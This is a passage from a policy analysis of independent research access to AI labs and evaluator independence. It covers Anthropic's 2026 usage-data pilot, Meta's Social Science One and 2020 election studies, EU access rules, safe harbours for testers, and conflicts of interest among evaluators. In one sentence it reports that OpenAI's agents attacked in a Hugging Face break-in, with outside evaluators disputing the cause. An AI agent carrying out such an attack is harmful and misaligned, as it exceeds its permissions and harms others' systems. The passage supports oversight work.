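
- Models, ideally before release, so that researchers can test what they are capable of.
- Usage data, meaning records of what people ask a model and how it replies.
- Internal records, such as unpublished studies, incident reports and logs of tests.

A lab may give outside researchers access as a favour, agree to it in a contract, or be required by law to provide it. The lab can withdraw access given as a favour at any time. A contract gives researchers some rights, but the lab chooses which researchers to sign one with. A law can give researchers access even if the lab would never have invited them.

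| | As a favour | Under an agreement | By law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Early access for a tester the lab invites | Testing by a government institute | Outside evaluation in the Massachusetts Senate's proposal |
| Usage data | Anthropic's published figures on how people use Claude | Anthropic's 2026 pilot with three research groups | Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act |
| Internal records | The transcripts OpenAI gave METR and Redwood | An audit that a lab chooses to commission | Annual audits in Illinois from 2028 |

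### Anthropic's 2026 pilot

In spring 2026 Anthropic let Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR design their own studies of how people use Claude. Anthropic said in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that it believed outsiders had never before run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data.

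Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Stanford and Oxford used conversations with the Claude.ai chatbot, and METR used sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic included only users on free or individual paid plans and left out its business customers, so nobody could have used the pilot to find out whether Claude reduces junior hiring at the firms that buy it.

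The researchers never saw a conversation. They worked through a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio:

1. The researchers write a set of questions, such as whether Claude pushes back on the user at any point.
2. Claude reads each conversation and answers every question about it.
3. The tool counts the answers to multiple-choice questions. It groups similar answers to open-ended ones into clusters, and Claude describes each cluster.
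4. The tool drops any cluster with too few conversations or users.
5. Anthropic's staff review the remaining clusters, then send the researchers the descriptions and counts.

The contracts let Anthropic review the work on only four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. The groups could otherwise publish whatever they found. These terms are better than those of the partnerships that Strauss and colleagues describe, in which the company has to approve publication. Accuracy is the loosest of the four grounds, because a company could use it to dispute an unwelcome conclusion. Anthropic says it asked only for some corrections to how the groups described its tool's methods.

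| Decision | Who made it in the pilot |
|---|---|
| Choosing the question | The outside groups, within the limits of the tool and the sample |
| Paying and staffing | The groups supplied the researchers, and Anthropic paid to run the tool |
| Granting access | Anthropic |
| Designing the study | The groups, with technical help from Anthropic |
| Publishing | The groups, subject to Anthropic's four grounds for review |
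| Acting on the results | Anthropic |

Anthropic also chose the groups. According to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), it wanted expertise it lacked, but it also picked groups it already knew and trusted to handle the problems of a pilot. That is sensible for a first attempt, but a critic Anthropic distrusted could not get access. The company has since invited other researchers to register their interest.

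### What the three groups found

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, a Stanford team (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorted the tasks people brought to Claude by how easily a mistake could be undone, who would see it and how much damage it might do. They report that 56% of the tasks they could assess were consequential or high-stakes, with legal and financial questions carrying the highest stakes. People led the work in 72% of conversations. About half of all conversations hit some difficulty, which often helped users clarify what they wanted.

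Anthropic (2026) summarised the first result by saying that over half of Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks. This seems to be an overstatement, because 34% of conversations contained no task to assess:

share of all conversations = 56% × (100% − 34%) ≈ 37%

Readers can catch the mistake because the Stanford team published its own figures.

The other two groups had only early results in August. The Oxford researchers found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. This doesn't show that Claude's manner changed users' moods, since friendly users may also draw friendlier replies. METR compared how long programming tasks took with AI to Claude's estimates of how long they would have taken without it. Newer models appeared to save more time.

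None of these findings is very awkward for Anthropic, so the pilot hasn't yet tested its promise to let outsiders publish awkward ones.

### Badly worded questions and missing clusters

Claude's answers depend heavily on how researchers word their questions. Anthropic's staff refine their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups couldn't do this on Claude conversations because each attempt would have needed another privacy review. They practised instead on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI, where they could read the originals and check the answers. But WildChat contains more casual and creative writing than Claude's traffic, and some questions that had worked on it produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic withheld the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording was flawed.

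The Stanford team's checks show how hard it is to validate such a method. For each question, the researchers labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with Claude's. The two matched 56% of the time at first, so the team reworded the questions until they matched every time. A perfect score on ten conversations is weak evidence, even if the conversations are new. A classifier that is right only 74% of the time will still get all ten right about once in 20 attempts:

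0.74^10 ≈ 0.05

The Stanford team had also adjusted its questions to fit those same ten conversations, which makes the perfect score weaker still.

Anthropic warns that Claude tends to exaggerate problems, and will find a fault in every conversation if the question requires one. The company's published accuracy figures cover only the topics of conversations, whereas the Oxford group studied users' feelings and Claude's behaviour. Outsiders who can't read the conversations therefore have to trust the lab's product to analyse them accurately.

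Before sharing the results, Anthropic altered or removed 1.9% of the Stanford clusters it reviewed, 3.3% of Oxford's and 1.8% of METR's. These clusters covered between 3% and 4.3% of each group's conversations. Anthropic gave a reason each time. It says it shared most evidence of misuse and held back only descriptions of how people got around Claude's safeguards. Shao and colleagues describe the removals more broadly, as conversations that broke the usage policies. Anyone who uses the data to study misuse needs to know which description is right. The affected clusters could contain a rare kind of harm, since 4.3% of 250,000 conversations is more than 10,000.

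### Social Science One

Meta has made two similar arrangements with researchers, and outsiders have had longer to find problems with them. In 2018 the company, then called Facebook, agreed to share data through a new organisation, Social Science One, which would choose the researchers. Facebook would have no say in that choice or in what the researchers published, so it gave up more control than Anthropic did in its pilot.

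King and Persily, the two professors who designed the scheme, expected the first dataset to take about two months, but it took 20 (*Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*). They spent most of that time negotiating with Facebook about privacy law and waiting for it to build secure systems. Facebook released the data in February 2020, nearly two years after promising it (Axios, *Facebook finally gives researchers access to promised data*, 2020). The dataset covered 38 million web links and the types of people who had viewed or shared them.

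In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, compared the dataset with figures Facebook had just published about its most popular posts, and the two didn't match. Facebook blamed a technical error, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*. *Addendum to: Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* explains that the dataset had left out Americans with no detectable political leanings, roughly half of Facebook's US users. Some academics had already published papers based on the data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no sign that Facebook did this on purpose, but Giglietto could spot the error only because the company had also published figures he could check the dataset against.

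### "Independence by permission"

Meta's second project was a set of experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Meta paid for the research, but the academics involved took no money from the company. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) said that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

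Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the project's independent observer and spent more than 500 hours in its meetings. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model. He explained in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the academics had the final say over design and interpretation, but Meta could object on privacy or legal grounds. Meta also kept the raw data and refused to let the academics invent new features to test.

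Meta refused one team's request for data on who follows whom. After the journal *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team was using a form of that data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything more.

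Meta's researchers also advised the academics to finish first the four papers they thought least likely to find large effects, perhaps innocently, since these were also the quickest to write. The papers found that changing people's feeds did not sway their political attitudes, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). Wagner and *Science* thought Meta then overstated the results.

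The 63 unreported temporary measures were a more serious problem. One experiment found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in Facebook's usual feed, which an algorithm ranks, than in a feed that showed the newest posts first. But Meta's measures, aimed at false claims about voter fraud, changed the usual feed partway through the experiment. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% over roughly that period.

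A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The fall overlapped with 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If untrustworthy content in the newest-first feed is set at 100, the usual feed averaged 59.1, and without the temporary measures it would have averaged:

59.1 ÷ (40/91 + 51/91 × 0.76) ≈ 68

On this estimate, Facebook's ordinary algorithm would have cut untrustworthy content by about 32%, not 41%. Bagchi and colleagues defined "untrustworthy" differently from the original researchers, so the figure is only a guide.

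Bagchi and colleagues found the problem in the dataset that Facebook had released through Social Science One. Meta didn't oversee or review their work. Although the dataset had faults, it let outsiders find something that a much closer collaboration had left out of its paper.

An AI lab could also change a model while outsiders are studying it, so researchers' contracts should require the lab to tell them when it does. Anthropic handled this well with METR by choosing a period that included a model release, so METR could compare usage before and after.

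### Access by law in the European Union

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a route that doesn't depend on an invitation. It covers online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Researchers must be studying "systemic risks" in the EU or what companies do about them. They have two ways to get data, according to the Irish regulator's guide, Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. They can ask a company directly for data that is already public. For private data, the Act sets out a longer procedure:

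1. The researcher applies to the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they need the data and can keep it secure, and promise to publish their results free of charge.
2. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request.
3. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also suggest an alternative.
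4. The regulator decides, and the company has to comply.

So far the companies have been slow to cooperate. In July 2026 the European Commission accepted a plan from X, formerly Twitter, to meet its duties on transparency and researcher access, and gave it six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). The Act also never defines "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that companies take advantage of this by offering only aggregated, anonymous, ready-made datasets. A researcher studying how a chatbot responds to a distressed teenager would learn little from those.

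The EU only recently began applying its Digital Services Act to AI. In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large services (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). It classed ChatGPT as a search engine because the Act has no category for AI services, according to a conference talk reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). The strictest duties apply four months after a service is listed, so ChatGPT's begin in about December 2026. OpenAI might argue that these duties don't cover conversations in which ChatGPT never searches the web. The Commission did not add Claude or Gemini in August.

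A study of loneliness could qualify, since the Act counts serious harm to mental well-being as a systemic risk. A study of junior hiring would have more trouble qualifying. Article 40 gives researchers data about a service but not early access to a model, so it wouldn't help anyone test a system before release.

### Legal protection for testers

Anyone can test a released chatbot without asking the lab, but doing so may break the lab's terms of use. A tester who tries to get instructions for a weapon looks much like a user who wants to build one, so the lab may close the account or sue. Even a weak legal threat can discourage researchers. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate after it published research on hate speech on the platform, and told some academics to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues.

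A safe harbour would protect testers who follow agreed rules. In a typical proposal, the lab could not sue them or close their accounts for good-faith research if they report dangerous flaws privately first and leave other users' data alone. A law would be more secure than a promise from the lab, because the lab could later change its mind. An independent body could decide who qualifies, because a lab might refuse to protect its critics and a criminal might claim to be a researcher.

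Labs may need protection too. Strauss and colleagues point out that a company could face legal claims over the usage logs or training data it discloses, and they think outside access probably requires safe harbours. Wagner wants rules to protect social media companies' own researchers when they tell outsiders how a platform works. These measures would help a lab that was afraid of the consequences of sharing, but wouldn't compel an unwilling one to share. That is why King and Persily asked regulators to create safe harbours and also to consider making companies share data.

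### Government institutes

Government institutes can often test models that academics can't yet use. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested Anthropic's models, as has METR, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*. An institute's staff generally use a model through the lab's servers, sometimes before its release, and the lab keeps the model itself. The lab may switch off some safeguards so that testers can see what the model could do if someone bypassed those safeguards.

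This access depends on the lab's agreement. Britain set up its institute in 2023 without legal power to demand access to a model, and Anthropic lists the testing among its voluntary commitments. A lab that disliked an institute's findings could offer it less time with the next model. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lets the European Commission require access to a general-purpose model to check that its maker is obeying the law or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can fine a company that refuses access.

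### Privacy and security

People tell chatbots about their debts, illnesses and marriages, and a leak can cost a company a lot of money. Facebook paid a $5 billion fine after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained an academic's data on millions of Facebook users.

Removing names doesn't always protect users' privacy. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the tool hides the last category, anyone can work out that one user was highly frustrated. Before publishing the pilot's data, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify people from it. They identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project.

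After the audit, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users in a cluster. That will improve privacy but make it harder to study small groups, such as people who become dependent on a chatbot. Social Science One used differential privacy, which hides individuals by adding random errors to the figures. An error of about ten hardly matters if 10,000 people viewed a link, but it makes the figure useless if only 12 did.

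Anthropic also draws a new random sample for each study, so nobody can follow the same users over several months. The pilot therefore couldn't have shown whether Claude makes people lonelier. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest "clean rooms", like those for US census data, where researchers analyse sensitive records but can't take copies away. They want independent boards to decide who gets in. This would allow more detailed research, but a board would have to weigh the risk to users. Some studies should probably go ahead only with the users' consent.

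A company can also use privacy as an excuse to withhold data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that Facebook cited privacy when it limited the data it gave academics, while giving private companies less restricted data for free. Anthropic's privacy rules guard against this by stating that an unflattering finding about how people use Claude is not a privacy harm.

Vetted testers can study an unreleased model on the lab's servers or premises, so the model never leaves the lab's control. A lab may also be right to withhold details of how users evade its safeguards, but an independent reviewer could check that it withheld nothing else. In the pilot, Anthropic itself decided what to withhold.

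The most practical objection to outside access is the amount of work it takes. Anthropic found that its pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time, and says this will make the programme hard to expand. Facebook needed dozens of employees to prepare the Social Science One data. But much of Facebook's effort went into building new secure systems, and a lab that had to admit researchers every year could reuse such systems for each new study.

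## Whether outside researchers and overseers are independent

Outside researchers' findings would be hard to trust if the researchers depended on a lab for money, took orders from a government, or all thought about AI in the same way, even if the lab gave them all the access they wanted. Sceptics argue that a compromised outsider can do more harm than an openly self-interested lab, because people discount a company's praise for its own product but may believe an evaluator that calls itself independent.

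An invented example shows how false assurance works. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and evaluators pass 95% of the safe ones. A strict evaluator mistakenly passes 20% of the dangerous models, while a lenient one that wants to please the lab passes 80% of them. The chance that a model is dangerous even though it has passed is then:

strict evaluator: (0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

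lenient evaluator: (0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 8.6%

The risk was 10% before any test, so the public learns very little from the lenient evaluator's pass. Someone who mistook the lenient evaluator for the strict one would underestimate the risk almost fourfold.

Each outside body's ties are worth examining, but they are not a reason to rely on the labs instead, because a lab that judges its own model has a stronger conflict of interest. *Independent Evaluations*, by the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, acknowledges that companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. It also warns that forced openness could make companies examine themselves less rigorously, so labs may need private self-criticism as well as outside tests.

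### How grants can tilt a field

A company can influence a field by funding researchers whose views and methods already suit it, without bribing anyone or interfering in any study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection".

Imagine 100 academics who study chatbots and loneliness. Half use methods that tend to find harm, half use methods that tend to find little, and each publishes one paper a year. A company then gives grants to 20 academics in the second half, who can now publish three papers each:

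share of papers finding little harm = (30 + 20 × 3) ÷ (50 + 30 + 20 × 3) = 90 ÷ 140 ≈ 64%

The share rises from 50% to 64% even though nobody has changed their mind. The effect may grow over time, because academics who publish more tend to win prestigious posts, which give their views more weight.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that scientists funded by the tobacco industry were less likely than others to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Reviews by researchers funded by the soda industry were much more likely to find no clear link between sugar and obesity. These comparisons can't show whether companies chose researchers who already agreed with them or the funding influenced the researchers' conclusions, since both would produce the same pattern. It may be enough for a company to persuade regulators that scientists still disagree, even if it doesn't win the scientific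 argument.

The labs' grants could have the same effect. OpenAI judges proposals for its Economic Research Exchange partly by how well they fit its priorities, and Anthropic's fellows work under the company's mentors. This doesn't show that either company favours reassuring researchers. A lab preoccupied with catastrophes could skew research the other way by funding so much work on rogue AI that few people were left to study data centres' electricity use.

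Company-funded AI papers get more attention than others. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, December 2025) analysed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, identifying funders mainly from the papers' acknowledgements. Companies funded about 10% of the papers published between 2018 and 2022.

| Declared funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
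|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Other funders | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The gap is large, but the money may not have caused it. Companies may choose stronger researchers or more popular subjects. They also produce software that other researchers cite, such as Meta's PyTorch.

Some of the study's other figures overstate the difference. Gnewuch and Ruas say that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funders and 2% of those with none. They calculated this by dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers. The h-index is the largest number h for which h papers have at least h citations each. A company-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while a paper with another funder needed 893. They also report a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations,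 and say that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The correct figure is the square of the correlation, less than 2%.

They also describe company-funded research as insular because it cites other company-funded papers more than average, but the other two groups are even more insular by the same measure.

Citations can't show whether a company's money changed anyone's conclusions. The data also cover AI research in general, stop in 2022, and miss support that researchers didn't acknowledge, which might include free computing. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier study of papers specifically on AI's ethical and social implications, which found that 59% of those in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. Those ties don't prove bias, but they leave governments with fewer experts who have no connection to the industry.

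### Evaluators who want to be invited back

Evaluators usually test a model under a contract with the company that made it. In Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says evaluators have told her they must be careful because "we want them to let us back in". She asked what they were leaving unsaid to keep their access and contracts.

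Her account is second-hand and doesn't identify the evaluators, but the incentive is real, because a lab can refuse access without giving a reason.

Evaluators sometimes disagree openly with a lab they depend on. METR and Redwood Research needed OpenAI's transcripts to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but they still contradicted the company's account of why its agents attacked. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood wrote that losing official relationships with AI developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". Redwood can do other research, but a firm that makes its money testing unreleased models would find it harder to risk losing those relationships.

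Some evaluators and auditing groups seek funding from sources other than the labs. After leaving OpenAI, Miles Brundage founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of frontier models. The Decoder reported that AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from AI company employees who Brundage says "know where the bodies are buried". A lab's managers can't cancel an employee's donation as they could a contract. But employees may own shares in the lab, so AVERI's donors could lose money if an audit went badly for the lab.

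The labs prefer to keep control of outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, describes third-party assessment as a complement to internal teams that labs can use "where appropriate". Under this approach, developers would decide when to bring in assessors and how thorough the assessment should be. This can avoid wasting effort on badly timed tests, but it also lets a lab avoid a test it expects to fail.

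*Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes a more formal system in which AI companies buy services from private regulators that the government oversees. The government could then watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. The paper acknowledges that private regulators might help their customers cheat because they need the business. If companies could switch freely, lenient regulators would have an advantage, so the government would need enough money and expertise to catch them.

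### Orders from the White House

If a government pays for testing, politicians may control what the testers publish. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has tested Anthropic's models, is a small part of the Commerce Department. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The centre has had a difficult year:

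- In April a new director lost the job within days. The replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute now also serves as its acting director.
- In June Trump administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put a new executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal.
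- In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) took this from a report by The Information.
- In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House connection already existed. CAISSI officials had recently received a request to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre still wasn't publishing its research.

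The two former officials were anonymous, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that the administration could alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry, but none of these reports shows that it has done so.

A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. Other supporters think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. These are good reasons to send test results to the White House quickly, but they don't justify withholding the results from the public. While the centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has changed its findings.

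In August the Commerce Department also removed a passage from its scientific integrity policy that said findings should not be "suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes", according to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026). The policy applies to every agency in the department, so it should cover CAISI, though NPR's article is mainly about the Census Bureau. The revision is dated the day after the bureau released a report on voting by non-citizens, which was written by a team with ties to a think tank founded by former Trump officials.

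The change matters for research on jobs as well as safety. A national statistics office's findings on AI and junior hiring would be much less useful if readers suspected that a minister had approved them. The bureau still has some protection, because a separate federal rule requires statistical agencies to produce impartial data free from undue influence.

Groups other than industry and the White House could also apply pressure. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, who could all lobby a central regulator. Officials might come to share a group's outlook without taking a bribe. A public body could therefore exaggerate AI's harms as well as play them down.

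### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's panel on AI doesn't answer to any single government. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists members from universities, companies, governments and civil society. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

Private donors may still have influence. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an investigation for the British news outlet Byline Times, Ahmed (2026) reported that the panel has close ties to donors who helped finance OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

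A tie to a lab's investor is less direct than a salary from the lab, and it's hard to know which way it would push a panel member. An investor might want a report that raises the value of the lab's shares, but might also fund safety research out of fear of AI. The UN should disclose which members have such ties and how large they are, so that readers don't have to wait for a journalist to investigate.

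The problem stems partly from the panel's design. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments couldn't agree on detailed principles for the panel, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not set out how it would settle its rules of procedure. For the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, by contrast, all member states meet to decide the rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

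Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden had raised the issue two months before Ahmed's report. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, they argued that the panel had not made clear how it understood, secured and demonstrated its independence. Without independence, they wrote, the panel would be hard to distinguish from the many interest groups already trying to influence AI policy.

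A panel member can also have a non-financial conflict of interest. In September more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators, and Lost Coast Outpost reports that the head of the UN panel was among them. Experts are entitled to opinions on policy, but if the panel reviews the evidence on outside evaluation, someone who hasn't campaigned for it should lead that part of the work.

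### People who think alike

The Foundation for Freedom Online is an American group that campaigns against what it sees as internet censorship. Its article *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a system in which everyone involved benefits from alarm. In this account, AI companies commission evaluations, safety groups produce and interpret frightening incidents, and charities subsidise journalists who cover the dangers. Public fear then increases demand for evaluators. Some investors in the labs also support the organisations that assess them.

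Parts of the case are weak. The group objects that METR works with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that gets more than half its funding from the US government, and that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders. Views on immigration have no bearing on whether a model can break into a network. The article also traces individual careers to link AI evaluators to earlier disputes about social media, but these personal connections are not evidence that any test was wrong.

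The complaint about investors is stronger. Ahmed made a similar one about the UN panel from a very different political position. If evaluators published their donors' stakes in AI companies, the complaint about them would be easy to check.

The worry about a shared outlook also has some merit, because the field is small and people move between its organizations. Tom Cunningham went from OpenAI to METR, and Dean Ball co-wrote a proposal for independent audits before joining OpenAI. Such moves give evaluators useful knowledge of how a lab works, but may also leave them with friends at the lab or hopes of a job there. If nearly everyone in the field expects AI to cause a catastrophe, they may read an ambiguous result as a sign of danger and neglect less dramatic harms.

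Researchers could test whether evaluators' shared beliefs affect their findings by giving the same transcripts to evaluators who disagree about the danger and comparing their reports. If the reports matched, shared beliefs would matter less than critics fear. Labs and governments could also recruit from other fields, such as labour economics or hospital safety, though newcomers would need time to learn how the models work.

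### Influence over the rules

Companies can also weaken outside bodies by influencing the laws that set them up. Birhane, Angius and colleagues studied this in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), a project led from Trinity College Dublin. They call it "corporate capture" when regulation and public bodies come to serve companies instead of people.

The researchers reviewed academic literature and media reports and identified 27 patterns of capture. They then looked for those patterns in 100 articles and found 249 cases. The articles were published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, and international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

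The most common patterns Birhane and colleagues describe are controlling the public narrative, mainly by claiming that regulation stifles innovation or is mere "red tape", and avoiding or disputing laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. They also describe lobbying, retaliation against researchers and whistleblowers, large political donations, and AI companies hiring former policymakers.

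The study is more useful as a catalogue of methods than as a measure of how much power companies have. Its count depends on what journalists chose to report, and they were writing around the time of events that attracted lobbyists. It also doesn't compare the companies' influence with that of other groups. Some of its classifications are disputable, because a person can sincerely believe that a rule would slow innovation, and may be right about that rule.

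Still, several of the methods could affect evaluators directly. A company may be able to influence who is allowed to carry out an audit, even if it can't influence the audit itself. Anthropic's draft federal bill, for instance, would not have required evaluators to hold a licence. Birhane and colleagues recommend separating public from private interests and setting binding rules for contact between government and industry, as anti-tobacco campaigners have done.

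### Taking the choice of evaluator away from the lab

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants a new federal body to stand between the labs and their auditors. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) divides the work as follows:

- The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards.
- AI companies that opted in would pay fees to support the system.
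- The clearinghouse would decide which auditor examined which company.

The third part of the Federation's plan is the most valuable because labs would no longer award the auditing contracts. Today an auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the next contract. The Federation compares its plan with financial auditing, in which an independent board accredits the firms that audit public companies. The plan is stricter in one respect, because a public company can normally choose its own accredited auditor.

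Because the fee is opt-in, a lab that expected a bad report could stay out, and the clearinghouse would have a reason to keep the paying labs happy. A compulsory fee based on revenue would solve both problems, but Congress would have to pass it, probably over the labs' objections.

The clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and the administration has already told one federal testing centre to stop publishing. The Federation recognises this danger. It says recent Supreme Court decisions have limited federal agencies' independence, which is partly why it wants private auditors to do the work. The White House would find it harder to silence several private firms than one small office. But it could still pressure them by threatening their accreditation, so auditors would need fixed terms and a legal right to publish.

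Labs could also pay into a shared fund run by a separate organisation. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* cites as a precedent the AI Safety Fund, which the non-profit Meridian Institute initially managed. No single lab could then punish an assessor by withholding payment, although the labs could still cut their contributions together.

Under this plan, assessors would need strong security and a record of red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. These requirements are sensible for anyone who handles an unreleased model, but they favour evaluators the labs have already invited in, since a newcomer can't easily build a record without access. The plan would also give industry a say in the requirements, alongside academics and non-profits.

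| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with a lab | The lab | The lab | The evaluator wants another contract |
| Clearinghouse | Labs that opt in | The clearinghouse | Labs stay out, or the government interferes |
| Shared fund | Several labs | The fund's managers | Labs cut their payments or influence who qualifies |
| Government centre | Taxpayers | The government | Politicians stop it publishing |

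In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law setting standards for independent verification organisations and another creating a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to advise on whether evaluators should work inside the labs and what should count as an adequate audit. A registry would help the public see who the evaluators are, but it wouldn't stop a lab from choosing the most lenient one.

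### An independent audit of the wrong thing

An evaluator with no conflicts of interest can still achieve little if the law requires it to examine the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

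The Center's example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. Its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, and choosing better auditors wouldn't solve that problem.

These warnings can be used to judge other schemes. The new US laws on frontier AI do reasonably well on the first, at least for catastrophes, but badly on the second, because they don't cover hiring or loneliness. The third depends on what happens after an audit. If a lab can advertise a narrow pass as proof that its model is safe, the audit may protect the company more than its customers.

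Legal liability could make evaluators more careful about giving such a pass, because the risk of losing a lawsuit would give them a financial reason to resist a lab's pressure. NTIA raises the possibility that auditors might be liable for false assurance. But the threat of lawsuits might also drive out small non-profits, or lead evaluators to qualify their reports so heavily that nobody could use them.

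### Disclosure and checking

Disclosure is the easiest remedy for conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that technology research has lenient norms for declaring industry funding. Journals, conferences and public panels could require researchers to declare grants, free computing, special access to models, shares in AI companies and pending job offers. Evaluators could publish the terms of their contracts, including any right the lab has to review a report.

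This wouldn't prevent selection by funding. In the example of the 100 academics, all 20 could declare their grants and the published papers would still lean towards finding little harm. But with full declarations, someone could count how often each kind of researcher received a grant. Gnewuch and Ruas could see only the funding that authors chose to acknowledge.

Researchers can reduce the need for trust by publishing enough for others to check their work. A reader who doubts the Stanford team's motives in Anthropic's pilot can still use the team's figures to correct Anthropic's summary. An evaluator's independence matters most in secret tests of unreleased models, because evaluators with other funders usually can't repeat them. For those tests, it would be worth paying two evaluators with different funders to examine the same model and publish their conclusions separately.
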